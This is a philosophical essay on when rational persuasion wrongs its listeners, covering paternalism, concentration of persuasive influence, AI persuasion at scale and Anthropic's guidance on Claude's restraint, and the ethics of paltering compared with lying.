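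Tsai's later chapter on paternalism in general, *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, treats the distrust and the intrusion as separate objections, although they often occur together. He thinks the insult lies in how one person treats another, not simply in hurt feelings, which can have unrelated causes. He also thinks the insult is greater between people who know each other. If a government official says that Americans need to save more money, few will take it personally, but they are more likely to if a spouse or an in-law says it to them. But shared history and mutual trust can also make it acceptable for a friend to interfere where it would be wrong for a stranger to. So Peter's distrust is probably more hurtful, and his interference easier to justify, because he is Claire's father.

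This objection is weaker against the engineer, because a town bridge is public business and nobody needs to work out alone what sort of bridge they want before hearing from an engineer.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a published comment on Tsai, agrees that giving reasons can be objectionable but disagrees about why. It reads Tsai as holding that giving reasons is wrong because it undermines the value of the listener's life, and holds instead that it is wrong because it goes against her will. If the comment is right, Claire's father does not wrong her by giving his opinion when she has asked for it, however little he thinks of her judgement. If she has told him to leave the subject alone, he would wrong her by offering a single useful statistic, even if she then decided independently. Both conclusions seem right. But Claire has neither asked for advice nor forbidden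 it, and the same is true of most people who receive unsolicited advice.

Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, argues that rational persuasion, if it is paternalistic at all, interferes in someone's inquiry for the sake of what they will come to know or understand. He also argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. Peter's refusal to listen is one plausible shortcoming. But this reply has the same weakness as a strict definition, since we learn little from it about the arguments fathers actually have with their daughters.

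Galley argues more successfully by changing the details of the case. All persuasion involves a little distrust, because you have no reason to argue with someone you are sure will get the answer right without you. It also involves some trust, because giving reasons to someone who can't follow them is pointless. Suppose Peter had worried only that Claire might have missed a particular article, had acknowledged that the decision was hers, and had been willing to hear the case for philosophy. He would still meet Tsai's conditions to some degree, but few people would object. Galley concludes that meeting the conditions is not enough to make persuasion objectionable.

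Galley also argues that silence can be paternalistic. He imagines David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, talking to Rebecca, a pregnant waitress. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government falsified the science. David has the evidence ready, but decides she is a lost cause and says nothing. Galley thinks we have a prima facie obligation not to withhold arguments from people because we think they can't follow the reasoning. David would be free to keep quiet for other reasons, such as Rebecca having six tables to serve. If Galley is right, distrust can be insulting whether it leads someone to argue or to say nothing, and the argument itself is not the main problem.

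### When the listener simply defers

Terry Price raises a different worry in *Leadership and the Ethics of Influence* (2020), that the listener may end up deferring to the persuader instead of deciding for herself. A persuader wants the listener to reach a particular conclusion, while a good teacher may only want students to think. Galley replies that deference is often sensible, since people rely on botanists for facts about plants and ask for directions at petrol stations. Deference matters more for beliefs that help make someone who they are, such as moral beliefs and views about a career. For these, it is important to have what the philosopher Sarah McGrath calls transparent evidence, which shows why something is true, and not just opaque evidence, which indicates only that it is true. An exam question that asks you to prove a theorem is opaque evidence for the theorem, while a proof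 is transparent evidence.

Galley imagines that Agnes wants her daughter, Olivia, to become a vegan. In one version, Agnes presents a mass of scientific findings without expecting Olivia to see how they support the conclusion, because she cares only that Olivia ends up agreeing. Galley says this is not really persuasion. In another version, Agnes wants Olivia to understand the reasons but refuses to hear any against them. Olivia can still use her own judgement, so Galley thinks the fault lies in what he calls an "authoritative air", meaning that Agnes treats her daughter as able to receive reasons but not to offer any.

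This is a fair criticism of Agnes, but Galley goes too far in saying that rational persuasion by definition cannot prevent the listener from exercising her autonomy. He admits that Olivia might defer even when Agnes wants her to understand, and that this would leave Olivia worse off. He does not hold Agnes responsible, because she did not intend it. Yet a mother who knows that her daughter always gives in can foresee that this is likely, and people are sometimes responsible for what they foresee.

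The engineer faces a mild form of this problem. The town can reasonably take her word for how much weight the beams will bear. But whether the money should go to the bridge or the school roof is not an engineering question. If she knows people will adopt her opinion on that too, she has some reason to tell them where her expertise ends.

### Disrespect in political argument

In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall argues that there is a presumption against much political persuasion, including persuasion by good arguments. The presumption can be overridden, though even a justified persuader sometimes owes an apology. Marshall assumes that people hold on to many of their political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as keeping their place in a community, and that they or their friends regard those beliefs as proof that they reason well. He admits that the evidence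 for these assumptions is not conclusive, but cites a recent large replication in which social identity had a robust effect on how people evaluated evidence.

The persuader then has three options, and Marshall objects to each. She can ignore what the belief does for the listener, which is insensitive. A man whose family and friends all doubt climate change could lose a great deal by changing his mind, while his opinion makes almost no difference to the climate. She can tell him he doubts climate change only to fit in, which is uncivil. Or she can take this motive into account without mentioning it, which Marshall considers manipulative.

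Marshall's main example of the last option is a canvassing method that the researchers David Broockman and Joshua Kalla have tested. Canvassers listen without judging, exchange personal stories with voters and encourage the voters to draw out the implications. Conversations of about ten minutes shifted attitudes to transgender people and undocumented immigrants by several percentage points for several months. Marshall objects that the canvassers appear open-minded although they already know what they want the voter to conclude, and that they do not disclose their training. But he thinks the good they do may well justify the method.

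Insensitivity is the only one of these charges that applies to someone who just presents a sound argument, and it is not very convincing as a general charge. Marshall thinks that challenging a belief interferes with the aims it serves, and illustrates interference with the example of hiding a cousin's keys to stop him from driving to a white supremacist convention. But the cousin can't drive without his keys, whereas the man who hears a good argument about the climate can still keep his opinion and his friends.

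In a better example from Marshall, a man sits in a public booth and invites passers-by to change his mind about the moon landing, which he thinks was a hoax. A skilled debater takes apart his whole view of the world and ignores the signs that this is devastating him. The man agreed to a debate, and everything the debater says may be true, but she should probably have stopped or at least slowed down. This is a real complaint, but she could address it and still argue. Marshall suggests that persuaders can aim lower, for example by trying to convince a climate sceptic only that there are some reasons to believe in the climate crisis.

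### Five things that make influence wrong

Mitchell and Douglas start from the kinds of influence that people already think are wrong. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, they collect explanations of what is wrong with coercion, manipulation and the like, and then ask whether rational persuasion can have the same features. They list five:

- The influence interferes with the listener's autonomy.
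- It leads the listener into a mistake, such as a false belief or giving a reason too much weight.
- It disrespects the listener by treating her as less than a moral or rational equal.
- It harms the listener.
- The persuader lacks the standing to influence her in that way, much as a habitual liar is in no position to blame a friend for lying.

Mitchell and Douglas assume, without argument, that any item on this list makes influence pro tanto wrong. This is questionable for harm, as the case of the allergic child showed. But they need only one item to make one case of rational persuasion pro tanto wrong. They also claim only that persuasion can be wrong even though it uses reasons, not that using reasons makes it wrong.

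Their first case comes from Mills. A politician visits a blue-collar neighbourhood where many people have lost their jobs, and talks about creating new ones. He does not tell the conservative voters there that he supports gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian lobbying group that he does, but not that he plans to cut government spending on AIDS research. He saves the cuts for a rally of people who want to reduce the deficit. Everything he says is true, and each audience supports him for the reasons he gives.

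Mills finds this acceptable, because nobody can discuss every policy at every event and it makes sense to focus on what the audience cares about. Mitchell and Douglas answer that the politician avoids medical research because discussing it would cost him votes, even though the lobbying group may care about it as much as about gay rights. The group may also expect him to raise whatever concerns it most, and so conclude from his silence that he has nothing important to say about research budgets. If so, he has misled its members and arguably used them as tools for winning an election.

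This seems right, and it gives a way to distinguish tailoring from ordinary tact. A politician who leaves out farm subsidies when he speaks in a city is saving time, but if he leaves out the policy his audience would most want to know about, he is relying on their ignorance. The engineer would also be relying on ignorance if she told shopkeepers about the extra traffic and parents about safety, but told neither group that the new road would run past the school.

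Online, a persuader can also keep the same message and choose who sees it. Social media companies can direct an advertisement to the people most likely to respond to it, and those people may never see the messages sent to others. Mitchell and Douglas, who are careful not to exaggerate the effects, cite a study of Facebook advertisements in the 2018 midterm elections in Texas. The study found that the advertisements had almost no effect on turnout overall, though those about abortion raised it by 1.86 percentage points among women in competitive districts. These figures concern turnout, and the advertisements may not have relied on reasons at all.

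Their second case concerns whether the speaker has the standing to argue. Bertha has an unplanned pregnancy and is unsure whether to end it. Alice, an acquaintance, has a strong opinion and good reasons that she thinks Bertha would find convincing. If Alice offers them before Bertha has had a chance to think, she intrudes in the way Tsai describes. If she waits until Bertha has decided, she may cause pointless doubt and imply that Bertha chose badly. And at any time, Alice is in a poor position to press her on such a personal question because she barely knows her. A close friend might do so without wronging Bertha, especially if the friend made it clear that the choice was Bertha's.

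In an online version, Alice is an internet celebrity whom Bertha follows and thinks of almost as a friend. Bertha has not asked for advice, but an algorithm infers her situation from her online activity and shows her Alice's videos about the choice. Alice does not know that Bertha exists. Alice is harder to blame than the pushy acquaintance because she did not decide to approach Bertha, and the company that built the algorithm may deserve more of the blame.

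Their third case is paltering, which is the least surprising of the three, since most people would already call it a kind of deception.

### Under a strict definition, and beside a lie

If we count as rational persuasion only arguments like the engineer's speech with all the findings, given openly and with time to think, we exclude most of these cases. Ms. Jackson's doctor, the adviser who is planning a lie, Green and the politician with a message for each audience all withhold something they expect would change their listeners' minds. Peter is excluded because he is in a hurry. If he were more patient he would qualify, but he would also be much less to blame.

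James could qualify only by telling Jacques about the inheritance and giving him the best arguments that a life without God can be worth living. His plan would then probably fail. If it succeeded anyway, he would have brought about a death by honest means, which would be a terrible thing to do because of his goal rather than how he argued.

Alice's case is the clearest remaining counterexample. She could tell Bertha everything she knows on both sides, admit which choice she favours and urge her to take as long as she needs, and Bertha's choice could still be none of her business. The debater at the booth may be another counterexample. Google DeepMind's stricter definition might exclude both cases, but only by stipulation. So the claim that rational persuasion never wrongs the listener is probably false. This does only limited damage to the defender's position, though, because Alice's mistake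 is to raise the subject at all, and Bertha might have resented a prying question just as much as an argument.

A lie told for the same end would nearly always be worse. If Alice invented a medical risk to steer Bertha towards the same choice, she would intrude just as much, and Bertha would also be basing one of the most important decisions of her life on something false. Peter's case is slightly more complicated, because a lie might spare Claire the insult. If he told her that the philosophy departments had withdrawn their offers, she would not feel that he distrusted her or have to sit through an evening of statistics. But he would be trusting her judgement even less, and she would lose the choice altogether.

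The gap is narrower with the politician. If he lets the lobbying group assume that its research money is safe, its members may form the same false belief and cast the same votes as if he had told them so. James is the other difficult case. If he had used forged documents to destroy his cousin's faith, the forgery would hardly seem to matter beside the death. Still, the honest arguments left Jacques a little more protection, because he or a friend he confided in could have found any weakness in them, or asked whether life needs God to be worth living.

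## How argument can give a few persuaders power over many

Suppose the engineer wins over nearly every town in the country with the speech that includes all the findings. After ten years she has had more say over the country's bridges than the transport minister, though nobody elected her. This is an extreme case of concentration of influence, in which a few persuaders shape the beliefs of many people. Whether it is objectionable depends on whether persuading people gives someone power over them, and on what a country loses when so many towns rely on the same person.

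### Whether persuading people is a way of having power over them

In *Power: A Radical View* (first published in 1974), Lukes (2021) says that rational persuasion both is and is not a form of power. It is a form of power because the persuader causes the listener to think or do something that the listener otherwise would not. But the listener accepts the reasons autonomously, so we are inclined to say that the reasons, or the listener's acceptance of them, brought about the change, and not the persuader. Lukes suspects that this is a basic conflict, of the kind Kant described, between causation on one side and autonomy and reason on the other, and he sees no way to resolve it.

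Lukes holds that one person exercises power over another by affecting them in a way that goes against their interests. Where no interests conflict, he speaks only of influence. By this definition, the engineer has no power over the towns as long as her bridges are good for them, however many towns follow her. That seems too generous to her, since people can reasonably dislike depending on one person's judgement even while it serves them well, partly because they may not notice when it stops doing so.

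Lukes also says that any claim that someone exercised power implies a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. If three other engineers were ready to give the same report, the towns would have built the same bridges without her, and her tour changed very little. How much a persuader's arguments matter therefore depends partly on what other people would have said in her place.

*Noumenal Power* (Forst, 2015) defines power more broadly, as the capacity to motivate someone to think or do what they otherwise would not. Forst calls power "noumenal" because it works through what people accept as reasons, whether those reasons are good or bad. Soldiers in a tank have power over a crowd as long as the crowd treats the tank as a reason to go home. If people stop being afraid, the soldiers can still fire on them, but Forst calls this physical force and thinks it often shows that power has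 failed. Threats, lies and sound arguments are all ways of exercising power, and so is withholding important information to steer someone. Because power works through acceptance on this account, a listener's acceptance of an argument cannot show that the persuader had no power over her.

*Is Power Noumenal in Nature?* (2021) replies that the claim is either trivial or false, and that Forst's definition of power cannot be adequate. The dispute is mostly about whether all power works through reasons, and the engineer's case requires only that some of it does. But a definition this broad makes every good teacher powerful, so calling argument "power" is not by itself a reason to object to it.

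Forst objects to power only when it is domination, which he finds where unequal relations lack adequate justification and the people subject to them have little chance to question them. The engineer doesn't dominate a town that can cross-examine her and hire someone else. She might come to dominate it if she trained all the other engineers, sat on every inspection board and was the only person newspapers asked about bridges, even if she never said anything false. Forst therefore thinks that anyone studying power has to ask who can influence the reasons a society accepts.

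### Whose arguments people listen to

The political theorist Lynn Sanders thought this position is very unequal even among people with the same formal rights. Her article "Against Deliberation" (1997) criticised the idea that democracies should settle questions mainly by having citizens exchange reasons. She argued that some citizens are better than others at sounding rational and moderate, and that some will be ignored however good their reasons are. Levine, who teaches the article in a course on civic life, quotes her conclusion that "one cannot counter a pernicious group dynamic with a good reason".

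Sanders relied on studies of juries, which are useful here because jurors have equal votes and a duty to discuss the evidence. In those studies, women, non-white jurors and poorer jurors spoke less than well-off white men, were interrupted or dismissed more often, and were almost never chosen as foreman.

Cornwell and Hans (2011), in *Representation through Participation*, trace this research to the Chicago Jury Project of the 1950s. The project staged realistic mock trials with people from the jury rolls, and the jurors who talked most tended to be upper-class men in high-status jobs. Several later mock-jury studies also found that women participated less than men, and recordings of real civil juries in Arizona showed men speaking more. Forepersons are disproportionately men with higher-status jobs. They talk more than other jurors, who regard them as more influential.

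Cornwell and Hans then analysed questionnaires from 2,189 people who had served on 302 criminal juries in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Social status still affected how much jurors took part, but some of the patterns for race and gender differed from those in earlier research. Sanders's general claim therefore seems better supported than any fixed ranking of who gets heard. These studies also mainly measure how much people talk rather than whether they convince others, so the evidence for unequal influence is weaker than the evidence for unequal participation.

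In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Iris Marion Young distinguished between keeping people out of a discussion and letting them in but not taking them seriously. She wanted discussion to include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling as well as argument, so that people could make themselves understood to listeners who did not share their experience. According to Scudder (2015), Young and Sanders both hold that allowing only rational argument favours people who already have power.

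At the town meeting, a man who crosses the old bridge every day to visit his wife in a nursing home might tell a long story about the last time it closed. His story contains a reason the engineer may have left out of her figures, which is what two years of building work would do to people like him. If the town treats her figures as an argument and his story as a digression, she gains an advantage unrelated to the soundness of her case, though she hasn't wronged him and may not know he was there.

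Levine takes these concerns seriously but thinks they overlook that the powerful also often refuse to give reasons at all. Autocrats say "Because I said so", and ordinary people have long demanded reasons from rulers who would rather not give any. This is a strong reply to anyone who would give up on argument, since the man at the meeting would probably do even worse if the town decided by money or rank. It is a weaker reply to Young, who wanted people to keep arguing but also to listen to more kinds of speech.

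### Why unequal influence may still be fair

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought we should not even want citizens to have equal influence. In a 1987 article on political equality, he separated a person's impact, the difference she can make by her own vote, from her influence, which includes the difference she makes by leading others to vote as she does. The engineer has one vote in her town, like each of her neighbours, but far more influence. To make influence equal, a society would have to stop some people from learning more about politics, caring more about it or arguing better than others, or get them to keep their opinions to themselves. Dworkin thought this would spoil political life, because people who take politics seriously want to convince one another.

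He did object to the greater influence of the rich, but mainly because they have more than a fair share of wealth. When he later defended limits on campaign spending, he accepted that some citizens will have more influence because others admire them or find them convincing. But he argued that wealth should not determine who gets a hearing, because it has too little to do with the merits of an opinion.

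Niko Kolodny's two-part article "Rule Over None" (2014) suggests a similar distinction for a different reason. Kolodny thinks democracy matters because it helps people live as social equals, with nobody ranked above anybody else. He thinks this requires an equal opportunity to influence political decisions. A minister can impose a bridge on people who think it is a mistake, whereas the engineer's advice has no effect until they agree with it, so it is harder to see her as ranking above them. But for Kolodny, equal opportunity depends on informal conditions such as wealth as well as on the right to vote. A persuader who can afford to reach everyone, when her opponents cannot, would still have an unfair advantage.

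These limits are hard to apply because money also buys arguments. A steel company could pay for ten years of research on why old bridges need replacing, and every paper might be sound. Dworkin allows influence through reasons but not influence that comes from wealth, and the company's influence would be both.

The appeal to agreement also doesn't cover people who were not persuaded. A shopkeeper who hears the engineer, disagrees and loses the vote still has to help pay for the bridge. Listeners' freedom to reject the argument doesn't justify this to her, because she did reject it. A better justification would be that she had a fair chance to convince her neighbours, but this is less likely to be true the more concentrated influence is.

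### One good adviser and 1,001 voters

A persuader who gained her influence fairly can still make a group's decisions worse. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each is right 55% of the time, and their errors are independent, as in Alexander's similar example. On average, about 551 of them vote correctly, 50 more than a majority needs. Chance typically moves the total by about 16 votes, so the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

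Now suppose an honest persuader who is right 90% of the time convinces every voter. Each voter becomes much more accurate, so none has any reason to regret listening. But the voters are now all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 90% of the time. Over a thousand such questions, a majority of independent voters would make about one mistake, and the persuaded majority would make about a hundred.

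The persuader can do much of this damage without convincing everyone, and rival persuaders can undo it:

| How people vote | Average accuracy of a voter | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,001 judge independently | 55% | 99.9% |
| 100 follow one persuader and 901 judge independently | 58% | 94% |
| All follow one persuader | 90% | 90% |
| A third follow each of three persuaders | 90% | 97% |
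| A ninth follow each of nine persuaders | 90% | 99.9% |

The last two rows assume that each persuader is right 90% of the time and that the persuaders' errors are independent. With 200 followers, a single persuader practically decides the vote, because when she is wrong the other 801 people almost never outvote her followers. With nine persuaders, the voters rely on other people just as completely as with one, but the majority does as well as it did when everyone thought alone, so the harm in this example comes from concentration rather than from persuasion itself.

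The result depends heavily on voters judging independently, which real voters do not do. They read the same newspapers, went to similar schools and share the same prejudices. Suppose each voter is right 65% of the time on half of all questions and 45% of the time on the other half, where the obvious evidence is misleading. The average is still 55%, but the majority is almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right only about 50% of the time. A persuader who is right 90% of the time would be a great improvement. A country is better off following her if most of its people, left to themselves, would make the same mistake on more than about one question in ten.

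The example also assumes that people simply adopt the persuader's view, but an argument gives them something to check. If listeners accepted the persuader's argument whenever she was right, and each had an independent 55% chance of finding the flaw whenever she was wrong, the majority would catch nearly all her mistakes. If that chance were 40%, the majority would catch almost none. Many political questions also have more than two possible answers, or no answer that is right for everyone. For those questions, the argument against concentrating persuasive power has to be that it is unfair to people like the shopkeeper.

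### AI systems that talk with millions of people

An AI model that answers the same question for millions of people is more like one adviser than millions, because it tends to make the same mistakes in every conversation. It could spread those mistakes even if nobody intended it to persuade anyone.

In *Artificial Influence*, an early paper to raise the worry about concentration, Burtell and Woodside (2023) expected AI to shift persuasive power towards people with money, personal data and technical expertise. They pointed out that political campaigns have needed volunteers to knock on doors, while a campaign using AI that could talk to each voter individually would need almost no people. The AI could also reach millions of people at once, whereas ideas have usually spread from one person to another. They feared that opinion might then change faster than political institutions could cope with.

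Volunteers and word of mouth spread arguments slowly, but they also act as a check on campaigns. A campaign has to convince its volunteers before they will try to convince anyone else, and a person who finds an argument weak is unlikely to pass it on to a neighbour.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi coined the word "hypersuasion" in 2024 for the persuasive power he feared AI would have. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, explains it as influence that is overpowering and even irresistible, yet cheap and easy to use on a large scale. Influence that listeners could not resist would hardly count as rational persuasion. But cheap, large-scale influence could cause trouble even if each conversation had only a modest effect.

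In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) makes roughly this argument. McKenna thinks Floridi is too alarmed about how persuasive AI is, because people are generally wary of attempts to influence them and early studies found AI about as persuasive as humans. But McKenna still finds a reason to worry, even assuming that the people who run the systems use them to give real evidence and arguments for conclusions they accept.

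Nobody can think of every argument on a difficult question alone, so we depend on other people to supply a representative selection through what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments". The work of writing and publishing used to limit how many arguments any one person could contribute. AI removes most of that work, and a language model will argue for almost any conclusion. Very few companies can afford to build the leading models. McKenna concludes that these companies, even with good intentions, could come to determine which arguments people meet simply by producing so many on one side.

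It is easier to see how the companies could do this than why they would. A company that sells the same model to both sides of a campaign helps each side produce more arguments. The man with the long story about the bridge could ask a chatbot to help him put his point in terms the meeting would take seriously, which would partly answer Sanders's complaint. So AI could make people more equal in argument while increasing the influence of the few companies whose models help them. That influence would be most worrying where a model favours one side in all its conversations, whether or not its makers intended this.

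McKenna also doubts that rules about acceptable uses would settle the matter. Suppose a health agency uses chatbots to argue for a new vaccine, and the rules permit AI persuasion only for true conclusions. People who distrust the vaccine will deny that the agency has met this condition, so they will dispute the use of the chatbots as well as the vaccine.

Anthropic addresses scale in its January 2026 constitution, which describes how its AI model, Claude, should behave and why. Anthropic wants Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments, and appealing to emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude should not use bribes or techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This is close to the usual line between rational persuasion and manipulation, though it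 allows more appeal to emotion than some philosophers would.

Anthropic also asks Claude to use even legitimate means of persuasion with restraint. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Claude may still share views and say that something is false, but Anthropic wants it to be wary of promoting its opinions, to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and to encourage people to think independently. By default, it should also avoid volunteering opinions on political questions, as most professionals who deal with the public do.

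This restraint makes the most sense when people have some independent judgement worth preserving, like the 1,001 voters who did so well alone. Where most people share the same mistake, a well-informed adviser who holds back leaves that mistake uncorrected. The restraint also depends on the company that chose it. Forst defines power as a capacity, so by his definition Anthropic keeps its power over Claude's users even when it tells Claude to use that power sparingly. Someone at the company still has to decide which questions need a balanced answer and which have a plain one, and Claude then applies that decision in millions of conversations.

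## True statements that mislead, compared with lies

The simplest rule for honest persuasion is to say nothing false, but this may not be enough to separate argument from deception. An engineer or a company with an AI model could adopt the rule, and a fact-checker could check whether they followed it. But an engineer who reports a bridge's rust and traffic and leaves out the load test would also be following it.

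### How palterers and their listeners judge it

Paltering is misleading people with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of President Bill Clinton, who told an interviewer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" between him and Monica Lewinsky. The relationship had ended months before, so the present tense made his answer true. Paltering goes further than staying silent while someone makes a mistake, because the palterer's words help cause it.

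Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. In the survey, 52% said they paltered (misled people with true statements) in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said they told outright lies that often. Nearly a third thought they were being honest when they paltered, but only 5% thought so when they lied. Francesca Gino, a co-author, later faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page on who collected the data for each study, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data for the survey but not for the other studies, and the fourth did not know. The experiments therefore look safer to rely on than the survey.

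In one experiment, 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land to a buyer who was secretly working with the researchers. The land was worth far more for shops and offices than for housing, and the sellers asked what the buyer planned to do with it. Some buyers admitted that they planned a commercial development, and others lied that they would build housing. A third group paltered, using true statements to mislead, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." The palters misled sellers almost as much as the lies did. Of the sellers who heard the truth, 92% believed that the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 8% of those who heard a palter and 3% of those who heard a lie. The lowest price sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after a palter and $45.2 million after a lie.

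The researchers then revealed the buyers' plans and asked the sellers to rate the buyers' honesty from 1 to 7. Truthful buyers scored about 6.0, palterers 3.0 and liars 2.3. The gap between palterers and liars could be due to chance, though with fewer than thirty sellers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. In a larger online version with 98 pairs of negotiators, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty 5.0 on average, while the sellers rated it 2.8.

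Palterers seem to think about whether their words were true, and listeners about whether they ended up with a false belief. Palterers have a reason to be lenient with themselves, and people who have just lost money have a reason to be harsh, so we cannot tell from these ratings who is right. In another experiment, people who imagined selling a car with engine trouble judged their own palter more severely if the buyer had asked directly about the engine. This suggests that palterers do feel some duty to tell the listener what she wants to know.

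### Whether it is better to mislead than to lie

Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, explains that she would be lying if she said "I'm an expert on statistics", but could give the same false impression by truthfully saying "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel". Many moralists have thought it better to choose the true sentence. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, retells the story of St Athanasius, who was in disguise when his persecutors asked him whether he had seen Athanasius. He answered truthfully that Athanasius was near and that they would soon pass him if they hurried.

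In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), Saul argues that misleading someone is morally no better than lying to them, other things being equal, and that someone who feels they have to deceive might as well lie, except in a few special contexts. As Barber reconstructs her argument, a moral difference would have to come from the outcome, the motive or the method. The outcome and the motive can be the same, and the difference in method matters no more morally than the difference between stabbing someone and shooting them.

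Barber replies that method does sometimes matter. If I want your bicycle, it matters whether I ask you for it or take it in the night, even if I would get it either way. But Barber agrees with Saul that it makes little difference whether a deceiver states a falsehood or only insinuates it. For example, an established professor who wants to push a brilliant student out of academia can call her mediocre in a reference, or can write only that her English is excellent and she attends tutorials regularly. Any experienced reader will take the second letter to mean that she is no good at philosophy. Barber would call both letters dishonest, because both express something the professor knows to be false.

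People often argue that misleading is less bad than lying because the listener draws the false conclusion from a true statement and so shares responsibility for it. Prindle Institute's *Why Misleading Is Wrong (but Isn't Perjury)* takes roughly this view of Supreme Court nominees who gave senators carefully worded answers. It condemns the nominees for misleading people, but adds that an audience is partly responsible if it is naive or fails to check.

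Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, gives two replies that Saul also makes. The first is that listeners have no real choice about drawing such conclusions, because conversation depends on assuming that the other person is trying to be helpful. A buyer who asks whether a car has had problems, and hears that it started last week in freezing weather, has to take this as an answer to her question. The second is that a victim's share of responsibility does not generally make the wrong less bad. If I leave my front door unlocked, I have been careless, but the burglar has wronged me just as much. Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, adds that it becomes practically impossible to hold speakers responsible if they answer only for what they explicitly say and listeners answer for whatever they infer.

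These replies are convincing, but Webber still thinks lying is worse, for a different reason. Someone who discovers a palter can no longer trust what the speaker implies but can still trust what the speaker says outright, whereas someone who discovers a lie can trust neither. Webber's example is an interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the British politician Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times within two minutes. Howard kept evading it and never said "no", so viewers could work out that "no" would have been a lie. A suspicious listener can ask a palterer a direct question, or ask whether there are any other relevant facts, with some hope of a true answer.

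This is an advantage for the town, because someone in the hall could ask the engineer whether the bridge had passed a load test. If she refuses to lie, she must either admit that it did or evade the question obviously. But people have to know enough to ask, and many persuaders, such as those who write leaflets, never face questions. For listeners who only hear the speech, selected true findings may do as much damage as the invented crack.

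A speaker may also deceive by staying silent, depending on what she owes the listener. In *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, Cohen (2023) agrees with the philosopher Thomas Carson that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. If the town hired the engineer to report on the bridge, her silence about the load test meets this condition. Cohen thinks that speakers have no similar default duty to reveal their intentions, because such a duty would invade their privacy. Under this rule, an engineer could keep quiet about her hope that the new bridge will make her famous, but she could not withhold the test.

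### Hiding evidence that might mislead the listener

The engineer might have a more respectable reason for leaving out the load test. Suppose she is sure the town needs a new bridge, and knows that a load test shows what the beams can carry today but little about how long they will last. She expects her listeners to stop worrying if they hear that the bridge passed. She would then be hiding a true finding to keep them from reaching a false conclusion.

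Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions:

1. The persuader aims to convince the listener of some claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
3. She knows of a true piece of evidence or information that she suspects the listener might take as important evidence against the claim.
4. She deliberately leaves it out because she is concerned that it could mislead him.
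5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

The second condition separates this from ordinary paltering, since the persuader is trying to give the listener a true belief. In Breakey's main example, Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position. She thinks his wariness would be mistaken, so she doesn't mention them.

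Breakey's first objection is that Bob has not consented to Anna's strategy. He presumably wants to decide using everything he would consider relevant, and Anna is more convincing because she appears to give him a full and frank account. Her strategy would not work if she told him about it, so it fails the same test of openness that Kant's argument suggests. The objection is strong because it applies even if Anna is right about abortion and about how Bob would react.

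Breakey's second objection concerns Bob's epistemic autonomy, his ability to form beliefs by assessing reasons himself. Anna has decided that Bob would reason badly, so she does part of his reasoning for him without telling him. He may end up with a true belief, but he does not know the full case for it and may give it up when he comes across the missing facts. He also remains prone to the error that worried Anna, since she never gave him a chance to make it and learn from it. Breakey adds that people's choices are less their own when someone has managed their beliefs in this way, and that many people value working things out for themselves, not just being right.

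Anna could reply that it is worth managing what Bob hears to some extent if this gives him true beliefs about important subjects. Breakey allows that this might justify her in a rare emergency, but not in ordinary life. He also points out that Anna may be wrong. People tend to overestimate their own rationality and underestimate other people's. By hiding the facts, she also loses the chance to hear an objection from Bob that might have changed her mind. This is perhaps the most practical consideration for the engineer, since a retired builder in the hall may know something about load tests that she doesn't.

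Breakey does not think that every omission is manipulation. He exempts the following cases:

- A speaker with little time may concentrate on what she considers the strongest points, though a long discussion will eventually remove this excuse.
- Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them.
- Everybody expects lawyers, politicians and salespeople to argue for one side, and someone who is openly trying to win a quarrel has given fair warning.
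- A scientist need not bring up pseudoscience, because her listeners can expect her to stick to science.
- A speaker can leave out evidence that she knows the listener already has.

Parents and teachers may also choose what children hear, partly because children's autonomy has less weight and partly because the aim is to help them judge for themselves later.

The exemption for advocates covers much of politics, so Breakey's argument applies more to people who seem impartial. He discusses ambiguous cases, such as newspaper columnists, doctors who favour a treatment but need the patient's informed consent, and a best friend who happens to sell cars. *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* suggests a sensible rule for such cases. A persuader who is unsure what people expect should assume they expect balance, because it is worse to mislead someone who expects honesty than to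 be honest with someone who expects a sales pitch.

Public health leaflets can seem neutral and still mislead with accurate numbers. The same article describes "mismatched reporting", in which a leaflet might list a drug's benefit as a 25% cut in the risk of a heart attack and its harm as a 0.1% risk of liver injury. If the risk of a heart attack falls from 0.4% to 0.3%, both figures are correct. But for every thousand patients, the drug then prevents one heart attack and causes one liver injury, which most readers would not guess from the leaflet.

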